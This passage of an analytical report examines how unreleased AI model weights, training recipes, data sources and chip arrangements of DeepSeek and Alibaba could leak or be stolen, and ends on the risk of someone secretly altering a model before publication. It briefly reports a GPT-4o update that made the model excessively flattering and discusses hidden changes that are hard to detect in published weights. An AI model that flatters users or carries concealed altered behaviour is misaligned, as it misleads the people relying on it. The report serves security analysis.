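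The evidence for DeepSeek V4 is more direct, although it rests on two unnamed people. They told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' head start to adapt their software, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Nvidia and AMD, which would usually see a major model early, received no access. DeepSeek and Huawei did not respond to questions. A copy of the story in Virginia Business is dated 25 February, and the preview came out in April at the earliest, so the Chinese chipmakers may have had access for longer than several weeks before release.

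Reuters did not establish what form the access took. To make a model run fast, a chipmaker mainly needs to know its architecture and the size of each block of weights, and could do much of the work with random numbers in place of the real weights. The chipmaker would need the real weights to check that the model still answers correctly on its chips. For a model like V4, which sends each token to only some of its parts, the chipmaker would also need them to see which parts are busiest. A developer could therefore hold back the weights until the last stage of testing, or let the chipmaker test them on the developer's premises.

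The period of early access may be getting shorter. Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools are cutting the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks".

A cloud company that wants to offer a model on launch day, like those that pay Moonshot for early access, must have the real weights on its servers by then. A customer that only wants to try the model can usually use the developer's API without receiving any files.

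Outsiders can sometimes gain unauthorized access to a model even when it is offered only through an API. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, through one of its suppliers. According to Euronews (2026), which relied partly on Bloomberg, the group belonged to a Discord channel that seeks information about unreleased models, and it had been using Mythos regularly. Anthropic had no evidence that the activity went beyond the supplier's systems. The group seems to have used the model without copying its weights, but the case shows that some people will go to considerable trouble just to try a model before everyone else.

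### The public record of theft

The clearest known loss of an unreleased model through a partner happened to Mistral. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled Mistral's. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 and finished pretraining it about four months before the leak, on the day it released its first public model in September 2023.

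Someone had quantised the leaked copy, storing its numbers less precisely to make the file smaller. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify where a copy came from. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it did not prevent it. Mensch played down the damage, saying the company had made good progress since. That is plausible for a model that old, although the same leak a few months earlier would have harmed Mistral more.

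Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. A leak like that of Mistral's Miqu model may not count as theft, but the distinction matters little to a developer deciding what to guard, because someone with permission to hold the files can do as much damage as a hacker. Good defences on Mistral's own network would not have stopped the Miqu leak.

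The public record probably misses secret thefts more often than leaks, because posting a model online reveals the loss, while a spy or competitor has good reason to hide it. A planned release makes a theft easier to hide, since anyone found running the model after the weights are public can claim to have downloaded it. The developer may have only its own access logs to show that someone took a copy earlier.

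## What do the technical papers leave out about training methods and data?

The value of a training recipe to a thief depends partly on how much of it the developer has already published. DeepSeek has published much of its recipe, and Alibaba somewhat less. Both explain their models' design and the order of the training stages, but reveal little about the text they trained on. Outsiders seem to have reproduced only the later stages of training.

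### What the two companies disclose

| Part of the recipe | DeepSeek (V3, R1, V4) | Alibaba (Qwen3, Qwen3.8-Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published | Published |
| Amount of training text | 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, 33 trillion for V4-Pro | 36 trillion for Qwen3; not given for Qwen3.8-Max |
| Pretraining settings | Detailed values | Method of choosing them for Qwen3, but not the values |
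| Sources of text | Broad categories | Broad categories for Qwen3 |
| Filtering | Brief description | Types of label used for Qwen3 |
| Data mixture | Withheld | Withheld, apart from the lengths of long documents |
| Rewards | Detailed for R1, general for V4 | Partly described for Qwen3 |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | Numbers and types for R1, but not the full set | Approximate number for Qwen3.8-Max |
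| Failed experiments | A few | Very few |
| Training code | Some low-level components | Apparently none of the code behind the main runs |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives precise training settings. For example, DeepSeek raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, held it there until the model had read 10 trillion tokens, and then lowered it in stages. An engineer could copy those numbers. DeepSeek wrote little more about the training text than that it had increased the share of mathematics and programming, covered more languages and cut repetition. It didn't give the share before or after the change.

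The data section of *DeepSeek-V4* covers a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens in two paragraphs. It lists the main categories of data (mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers). DeepSeek says it filtered out web pages that were mass-produced automatically or built from templates, but doesn't explain how it recognised them.

Alibaba did more elaborate work on its data but disclosed about as little of the result. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the company labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety, then trained many small models on different mixtures to find out which combination of labels worked best. The only proportions it published are for the final stage, in which 75 percent of the long-document text came in pieces of 16,384 to 32,768 tokens. The unpublished results would be well worth stealing because they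 would spare a competitor the same experiments.

Alibaba also used its own models to produce part of the corpus. One earlier Qwen model extracted text from PDF-like documents and another cleaned it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. Several Qwen2.5 models generated trillions more as textbooks, questions and answers, and code. A competitor could download the Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba released, but would still have to find the documents, write the instructions and decide which output to keep.

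Alibaba has disclosed even less about Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* listed the training data and methods as undisclosed and noted that there was no technical report yet. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* describes one detail of the reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments and receives a score. As Qwen added environments, an internal index of more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725. The index peaked at about 4,000 environments and then slipped slightly. Competitors therefore know roughly how many environments helped, but would have to build their own.

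DeepSeek has been most open about the reinforcement learning behind R1. Its first paper, in January 2025, was fairly short, but it added much more detail for the peer-reviewed version that Nature published in September 2025, and the current text of *DeepSeek-R1* includes it. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempted answers per question. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not easily check them. It used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 competitive programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It described how it built its set of about 800,000 fine-tuning examples and printed a few, but it has not released the whole set.

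By V4, DeepSeek had become vaguer about rewards. For tasks without a single right answer, such as writing, the model graded its own attempts against written criteria, or rubrics. DeepSeek explains the principle but doesn't say much about what the rubrics contain. It also says little about how it merged more than ten specialist models into one. The merging formula gives each specialist a weight, and DeepSeek says only that the weight usually reflects the specialist's importance.

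### Failures and code

Failed experiments are useful to a competitor because they show what not to try. DeepSeek described two in its first R1 paper, neither of which worked well enough at scale. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning as well as the final answer, and the other had the model search through a tree of possible solutions.

DeepSeek also described a serious problem in training V4, in which the model's error would suddenly jump and returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't stop it from happening again. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that send each token to different parts of the model. One remedy was to choose each token's route using a slightly older copy of the weights, and the other was to cap the extreme values. DeepSeek admitted that it didn't fully understand why these remedies worked. Any laboratory training a similar model could save a lot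 of time by reading those few paragraphs. A company's internal records must contain many more failures, especially ones that led to no published fix.

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published some of the software it uses to train and run its models. FlashMLA speeds up the part of the calculation that relates words to one another, DeepGEMM multiplies large tables of numbers, and DeepEP moves data between chips. DualPipe schedules training so that chips spend less time idle, and 3FS is a file system for large clusters. These components are valuable, but DeepSeek did not publish HAI-LLM, the in-house framework that coordinates its training.

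These omissions matter more now that models learn by carrying out tasks on a computer. V4 practised in DSec, a platform built on 3FS that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once. DeepSeek explains in some detail how the platform works, but anyone who copied it would still need tasks for the model to attempt and a reliable way to score the results.

### Could anyone rebuild the models from the papers?

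Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project in January 2025 to fill in what DeepSeek had left out. The project's page, *open-r1*, sets out three steps. The first is to recreate the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The second is to recreate the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which might require large new datasets. The third is to train a base model all the way to a finished reasoning model. Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step. It does not appear to have announced completing the other two.

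For the first step, Hugging Face collected 350,000 of R1's answers in mathematics, programming and science and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to train its equivalent model. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* reports close scores for the two models. On AIME 2024, the rebuilt model got 52.7 percent and DeepSeek's got 51.3. On MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, the rebuilt model got 89.0 percent and DeepSeek's got 93.5. The AIME difference means little because each of the test's 30 problems is worth more than three points.

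Keeping its examples unpublished therefore gave DeepSeek little protection. Anyone with R1 can use it to generate as many worked answers as they can afford, and DeepSeek's licence allows them to train other models on the results. Publishing a model's weights thus lets others recreate part of the data the developer withheld. It doesn't help them much with the rest of the recipe, because Open-R1 needed a finished R1 to start with.

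In *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues from ByteDance and Tsinghua University attempted something like the second step by applying DeepSeek's published method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent on AIME 2024 after training the same base model this way. Yu and colleagues' first attempt reached only 30 percent.

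They then made several adjustments and reached 50 percent in about half as many training steps. One adjustment loosened a limit on how much a single update can raise the probability of an unlikely word. DeepSeek's longer R1 text later disclosed that the company had set a similar limit very loosely and that this choice was crucial. DeepSeek's first paper therefore left out at least one detail that mattered, but a strong team made up for the omission about two months after R1's release.

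Both reproductions began with a base model that Alibaba had trained on undisclosed text, which may explain some of their success. DeepSeek says that the many examples of reasoning in V3-Base's web data gave reinforcement learning something to build on. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. Apparently the Qwen model had already learned useful habits in pretraining, and almost any further training brought them out.

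Nobody appears to have publicly rebuilt V3-Base or a large Qwen base model from its technical report. The expense is enough to explain this, so the lack of a copy doesn't prove that the missing data is irreplaceable. The reproductions do show that a capable laboratory can work out much of the later training itself, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

### How fast do recipes and weights lose value?

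Newer models can overtake a stolen one within months. Alibaba reported that the base version of its Qwen3 flagship beat DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14 of 15 tests with about a third as many parameters. Qwen3 came out four months after V3. DeepSeek also reported that the base version of V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, beats the 671-billion-parameter base version of V3.2 on most tests. Companies choose which results to report, but by either company's figures, a stolen copy of the older model would have become second-rate fairly quickly.

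A good method can stay useful for much longer. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, used it for R1 a year later, and was still using it in 2026 to train V4's specialists, with settings close to the earlier ones. Someone who had stolen GRPO before its publication could have applied it to each new model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory starts a large training run every six months at a cost of $40 million each, and steals a method that cuts that cost by 10 percent, or $4 million. The theft saves $4 million for each run that uses the method before everyone knows about it. If the method stays secret for 18 months, it might help with three runs and save $12 million. If the original developer publishes it two months after the theft, the laboratory benefits from one run at most, and saves $4 million or nothing.

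The main objection to guarding recipes is that good methods often spread within months. V4 contains several examples. DeepSeek trained most of it with Muon, an optimiser (the rule for turning errors into changes to the weights) that independent researchers introduced in 2024 and Moonshot adapted for large language models in 2025. DeepSeek credits a 2025 OpenAI publication for V4's cap on extreme values. It published one of V4's main architectural changes in a separate paper before releasing the model, so that idea stopped being worth stealing before V4's exposure window ended. Moonshot has also borrowed from DeepSeek, building its Kimi K2 model on V3's architecture.

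People carry methods with them when they change jobs. DeepSeek marks five of R1's contributors as having left. One of them, Luo Fuli, went on to lead model development at Xiaomi, and Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, left Alibaba in March 2026. There is no sign that either took anything confidential, but an experienced engineer will remember what worked. DeepSeek's author list also describes who worked on reward design, data selection and training stability, which probably helps recruiters and spies decide whom to approach.

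Even files that come with the weights can reveal something about the training data. A model's tokenizer divides text into the pieces the model reads. Developers usually build one by repeatedly merging the pair of pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what was common in the sample. Hayase and colleagues showed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that this order is enough to estimate the shares of different languages and of code in the sample. The full training corpus may have a different mix, though. DeepSeek, for example, says it adjusted the sample for V3's tokenizer to handle many languages efficiently.

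The speed at which secrets spread therefore depends a lot on their form. The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| What the thief takes | What ends most of its value | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint due for release | Publication, or a better open model | Days to months |
| Method that fits in a few sentences | Publication, a staff move or independent discovery | Months, occasionally longer |
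| Settings tuned for one model | A change of size or architecture | One or two models |
| Filtering system, data labels and test results | New sources of text and better filters | Perhaps years |
| Environments with reliable scoring | Models that find the tasks too easy | Several training runs |
| Records of failed experiments | Changes that make the failed ideas worth trying again | Perhaps years |

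A company like DeepSeek, which explains many of its methods within months, has less to lose from the theft of a finished idea than a company that never publishes. Theft of its data work and training environments would do more damage, because its papers only outline them and they take a lot of work to recreate.

### The origin of the data as a secret

A developer may hide where its data came from even when the data gives it no technical advantage. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on plain web pages and e-books, but it doesn't name the sites or the source of the books. In a 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that handles images and text, the company named Anna's Archive as a source of e-books. That site indexes pirated books. V3's books may have come from somewhere else, but a company has an obvious reason to stop disclosing such sources.

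In June 2025 an American federal judge ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that fair use did not cover Anthropic's building of a permanent library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. The case depended on which files Anthropic had downloaded and kept. A Chinese developer is harder to sue in the United States, but Alibaba has businesses and shareholders abroad, and its records could be just as useful to a claimant.

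Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. A summary reveals much less than a list of files, so the complete records remain sensitive.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. Bloomberg reported at the same time that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the underlying logs. In February 2026, OpenAI alleged in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised their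 origin to get around its access restrictions.

Anthropic made more specific claims later that month, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It did not name Alibaba. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. In DeepSeek's case, it also described shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and said it had traced some accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims without the logs.

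DeepSeek's most detailed reply concerns R1 and predates Anthropic's accusation. During Nature's peer review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The long R1 text adds that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Those answers could explain why V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, as users noticed soon after its release. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. But distillation usually takes place after pretraining, so this denial answers only part of the accusation.

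The reproductions are better evidence in DeepSeek's favour. Yu and colleagues obtained strong reasoning from reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, without a stronger model to copy. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the R1 paper, told Nature's news team that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' results showed that the method worked well enough without them. OpenAI also hid from users the full reasoning of o1, the obvious model to imitate at the time. The R1 paper's central claim therefore seems sound, although DeepSeek could still have used outside answers for other skills.

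DeepSeek does not appear to have answered Anthropic in detail. Others pointed out that 150,000 exchanges is a small number, and that Anthropic had itself trained on books without permission. If every exchange had produced one usable example, the total would equal about 19 percent of the 804,745 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That would be a noticeable addition to the fine-tuning data but a negligible one to a corpus of trillions of tokens. The count may also understate the value of the answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude explain its reasoning step by step and grade other answers against rubrics, and good grading can influence a long period of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says V4 did its own grading, but its papers don't describe the rubrics in enough detail to tell whether Claude helped develop them.

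DeepSeek's internal records could probably settle the matter. They should show which model wrote each training example, which accounts the staff used and which examples reached the final dataset. A company would want to keep such records if they helped its defense, but would have reason to restrict or destroy them if they showed wrongdoing. Even a company that had followed the rules might worry about a few careless employees, or about American officials looking for grounds to impose sanctions. A competitor's lawyers or a foreign government could use stolen records as they are, without chips or engineers.

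## Why do open-weight developers keep their computing arrangements secret?

A foreign government could use a developer's computing records against it as easily as its data records. A developer could lose its suppliers if there were proof that it had chips barred by American export controls. DeepSeek has published chip counts and training costs for V3 and R1, and Alibaba advertises parts of its plans, but neither has fully disclosed which chips it uses, how it got them, where they are and who operates them.

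### What the weights reveal about the chips

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* set out a way to use a model's weights alone to identify the type of chip it was trained on. Until then, a downloaded model seemed to reveal almost nothing about the computers that trained it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, leads Unemployment Labs.

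Training starts from random numbers, which a chip's many cores generate in parallel. The same seed (the random number generator's starting value) therefore produces different arrangements on chips with different numbers of cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that matched those traces.

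DeepSeek's V3 matched Hopper, an older generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100 and H800. V4-Flash and V4-Pro matched Blackwell, a newer generation that Nvidia can't export to China without an American licence. The group confirmed the V4-Flash match on real Blackwell chips, and its method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. This is strong evidence about the chips DeepSeek used to start each V4 model, but weaker evidence about those it used for the rest of the training. It doesn't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

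Outsiders can also estimate how much computing a model took. A common rule is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Unemployment Labs combined this rule with assumptions about how long and how efficiently the chips ran, and estimated that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, while DeepSeek had reported 2,048. For V4-Pro the best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000.

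A developer can make such estimates harder by withholding the token count, as Alibaba did for Qwen3.8-Max. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, the rule gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but that token count is a guess. ChinaTalk (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly the same level.

### What DeepSeek says it spent

DeepSeek has published its costs for V3 and R1 in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

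| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

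DeepSeek based its dollar figures on an assumed chip rental price of $2 an hour, not on what it actually paid, and the V3 total leaves out the cost of earlier research. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining took less than two months on 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek first published R1's costs in the Nature version of its paper. The $294,000 that made headlines covers only turning V3-Base into R1. The base model cost another $6 million or so, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gives R1's training time as 80 hours on 512 H800s, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists another 198 hours for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also tested its ideas on a smaller model using older A100 chips, but gave no cost for those tests.

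Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The higher estimates probably include research or hardware purchases.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total chip stock are less reliable. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 Hopper chips, but thought they were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia made for China. It believed DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs it. DeepSeek has said how many chips it used for particular training runs, but not how many it owns or rents, so it could have 50,000 and still have used only 2,048 for one run.

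### Did DeepSeek use chips it could not legally buy?

DeepSeek has confirmed that it used A100s and H800s. The United States banned exports of the A100 to China in October 2022 and of the H800 a year later. Nvidia says DeepSeek acquired its H800s lawfully.

In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s, not H100s.

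In December 2025 a press report alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips smuggled into China in dismantled servers. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to support the story and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched. Shortly before V4 came out, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters report, the official did not explain how DeepSeek got the chips or how Washington knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the chips. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the overuse of export controls in response.

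The fingerprint in V4's weights supports the official's claim about the type of chip, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia. Mahadik (2026) notes in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies remotely use chips in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia could export Blackwells at the time.

Buying through a foreign subsidiary is another possible route. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports that American officials feared some Chinese firms had done this. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs American export controls, told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

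*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That suggests large-scale smuggling, but the estimate covers the whole country, so we can't infer from it how many chips reached DeepSeek.

### Training abroad and on Chinese chips

The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Alibaba's part remains unconfirmed, but the practice is widespread. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

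Alibaba also has its own data centres abroad. The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East* lists Malaysia, Germany and the United Arab Emirates among the places where it is expanding. These sites serve cloud customers, so they are not evidence that Alibaba trains Qwen there. The newest Qwen models that Unemployment Labs could read matched Hopper, which is consistent with training either in China or abroad.

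DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips seems to have gone further for running models than for training them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend to run the model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how an outside team later trained the V4 models further on a large Ascend system. This shows that Huawei's chips can handle some training, but not that DeepSeek itself used them for it.

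Alibaba makes a stronger claim for its own chips. Eddie Wu told investors in November 2026 that the next Qwen model was training on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor subsidiary (TechNode, *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model*, 2026). He also said Alibaba's own hardware would "gradually" take on training and other work for the group and its cloud customers (Global Times, *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, 2026). He did not say that it had already replaced Nvidia's.

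Outsiders can test Wu's claim by checking the new model for an Nvidia fingerprint only if Alibaba publishes the weights. Unemployment Labs found no such fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan, another Chinese company, says it trained entirely on non-Nvidia chips.

### What a leak could cost

The most immediate danger is losing access to chips. Under an American rule in force since 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world may need a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 or H800 counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The cluster that trained V3 was nearly three times that size. Data centres that already provide this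 much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the license requirements also cover computing used to train models for Chinese companies. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid them by having a foreign partner train a model and hand it over.

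A leaked invoice from 2024 could also create legal trouble for a supplier that believed it was obeying the law. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now considers such deals with Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

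Suppliers have already come under pressure. The US government has blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia has told cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A provider close to that minimum has good reason to drop a large Chinese customer.

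A competitor would be more interested in the scale and timing of the next model. V3 needed about 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster. Anyone who knew the size of the cluster, the amount of text and the starting date could have predicted when pretraining would end, about 54 days after it began. A competitor could time its own launch around that date, and a thief could wait until then to steal a finished checkpoint.

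Alibaba discloses some of this information itself. On 22 September 2026 it said that Qwen4 was in training and that the Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 series would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*. The Qwen4-Max preview followed 50 days later. Alibaba sells chips and cloud computing, so announcing such large models also advertises its products. A leaked schedule would be more useful to a competitor if it included the number of chips and the expected finishing date.

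An intruder would want the addresses of the sites, the software that manages the servers and the names of the people who maintain them. With these details, the intruder could look for flaws in the software before connecting to the developer's network, or bribe or impersonate one of the maintenance company's technicians. A training cluster is an attractive target because it may hold several unreleased models at once, as DeepSeek's did when the company used specialist models to train V4. Many employees and suppliers know these details, so secrecy won't stop a determined attacker, but it does slow the preparation. The Chinese government also considers some of this knowledge sensitive, and its draft export rule of October 2026 covers computing-cluster technology.

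### When another company runs the servers

A developer that rents computing power has to send its training data to another company's data centre and keep its checkpoints there, often for weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying a total of about 80 terabytes of training data. They planned to train a model on rented Nvidia servers and bring the weights home. The data and weights were at risk during travel and in the data centre.

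Encryption protects model weights on a drive or crossing a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them, so whoever controls the server's underlying software may be able to copy them. Recent Nvidia chips have a mode that shuts the server's operator out of the chip's memory, if the customer sets it up correctly and the hardware has no serious flaws. The operator can still cut the power or the network connection.

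One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may rent them out, so the developer has to trust the staff of all three. It also has to trust local courts and police not to seize the machines. Using its own data centre abroad would involve fewer companies, but local law would still apply. There is no publicly confirmed theft of weights, so the concern about rented sites is based on how many people have access.

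American rules also increase the number of people who know about these arrangements. Exporters must keep records of whether a foreign data centre has checked its customers for Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An earlier licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires applicants to list remote users in China. A developer's name may therefore end up in the files of the data centre, the chip supplier and the American government, even if its own staff tell no one.

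The law firm Baker McKenzie describes another licence condition, which applies to chips that a company will rent out. The applicant must verify that weights trained on those chips will go only to users the licence names, unless BIS gives permission. A developer that publishes its weights can't name everyone who will download them. Read literally, the condition would let a Chinese developer train a model on such chips but not publish its weights without American approval.

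## What could go wrong if someone altered a model before its release?

Anyone who can copy a checkpoint from a rented server may also be able to change it there. Stealing an unreleased model mainly harms its developer, but if someone alters the model and the developer then publishes it, the change mainly harms the people who download it.

Publishing the weights doesn't obviously make an alteration more harmful. An altered hosted model reaches every user at once, and outsiders can't inspect its weights. When the weights are public, independent researchers can test them for as long as they like, and people who saved a good copy don't get a bad one unless they download the model again.

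A developer cannot withdraw published weights after someone finds a problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Publication therefore makes an alteration somewhat easier to find but much harder to undo. The second effect matters more if hidden changes are difficult to find even with access to the weights, as the evidence suggests.

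### How far an altered file could travel

Sources disagree about the period covered by Alibaba's figure of 3 billion Qwen downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives it as the total for the previous six months. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) calls it a cumulative total across all platforms, as does a China Daily article republished as CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Hugging Face's own count, from a report of 14 August, is about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or nearly 10 million a day. This count excludes other sites such as China's ModelScope.

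Repeated automated downloads inflate all these counts. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same report, one small model from 2021 had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but only 5,156 users had marked it as a favourite.

According to the same summary, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1 percent. An attacker who wanted to reach as many machines as possible might therefore prefer a small Qwen model to the flagship. But a hosting company can serve a flagship to thousands of customers after downloading it once.

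An altered model could also spread through derivatives, the models that other people make by retraining, compressing or converting it. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, about half the 300,000 or more that Alibaba claims. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that users added 180 to 210 a day. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which is cited in *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, an essay by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital.

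Many people never download the developer's own file. To run a large model on an ordinary computer, they usually need a compressed version, often in a format called GGUF. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face hosted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had made 54. Anyone who made one of the others could have introduced a fault, by accident or on purpose. Casper and colleagues point out that long supply chains like this give a single person more opportunities to add harmful behaviour.

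### Where someone could make the change

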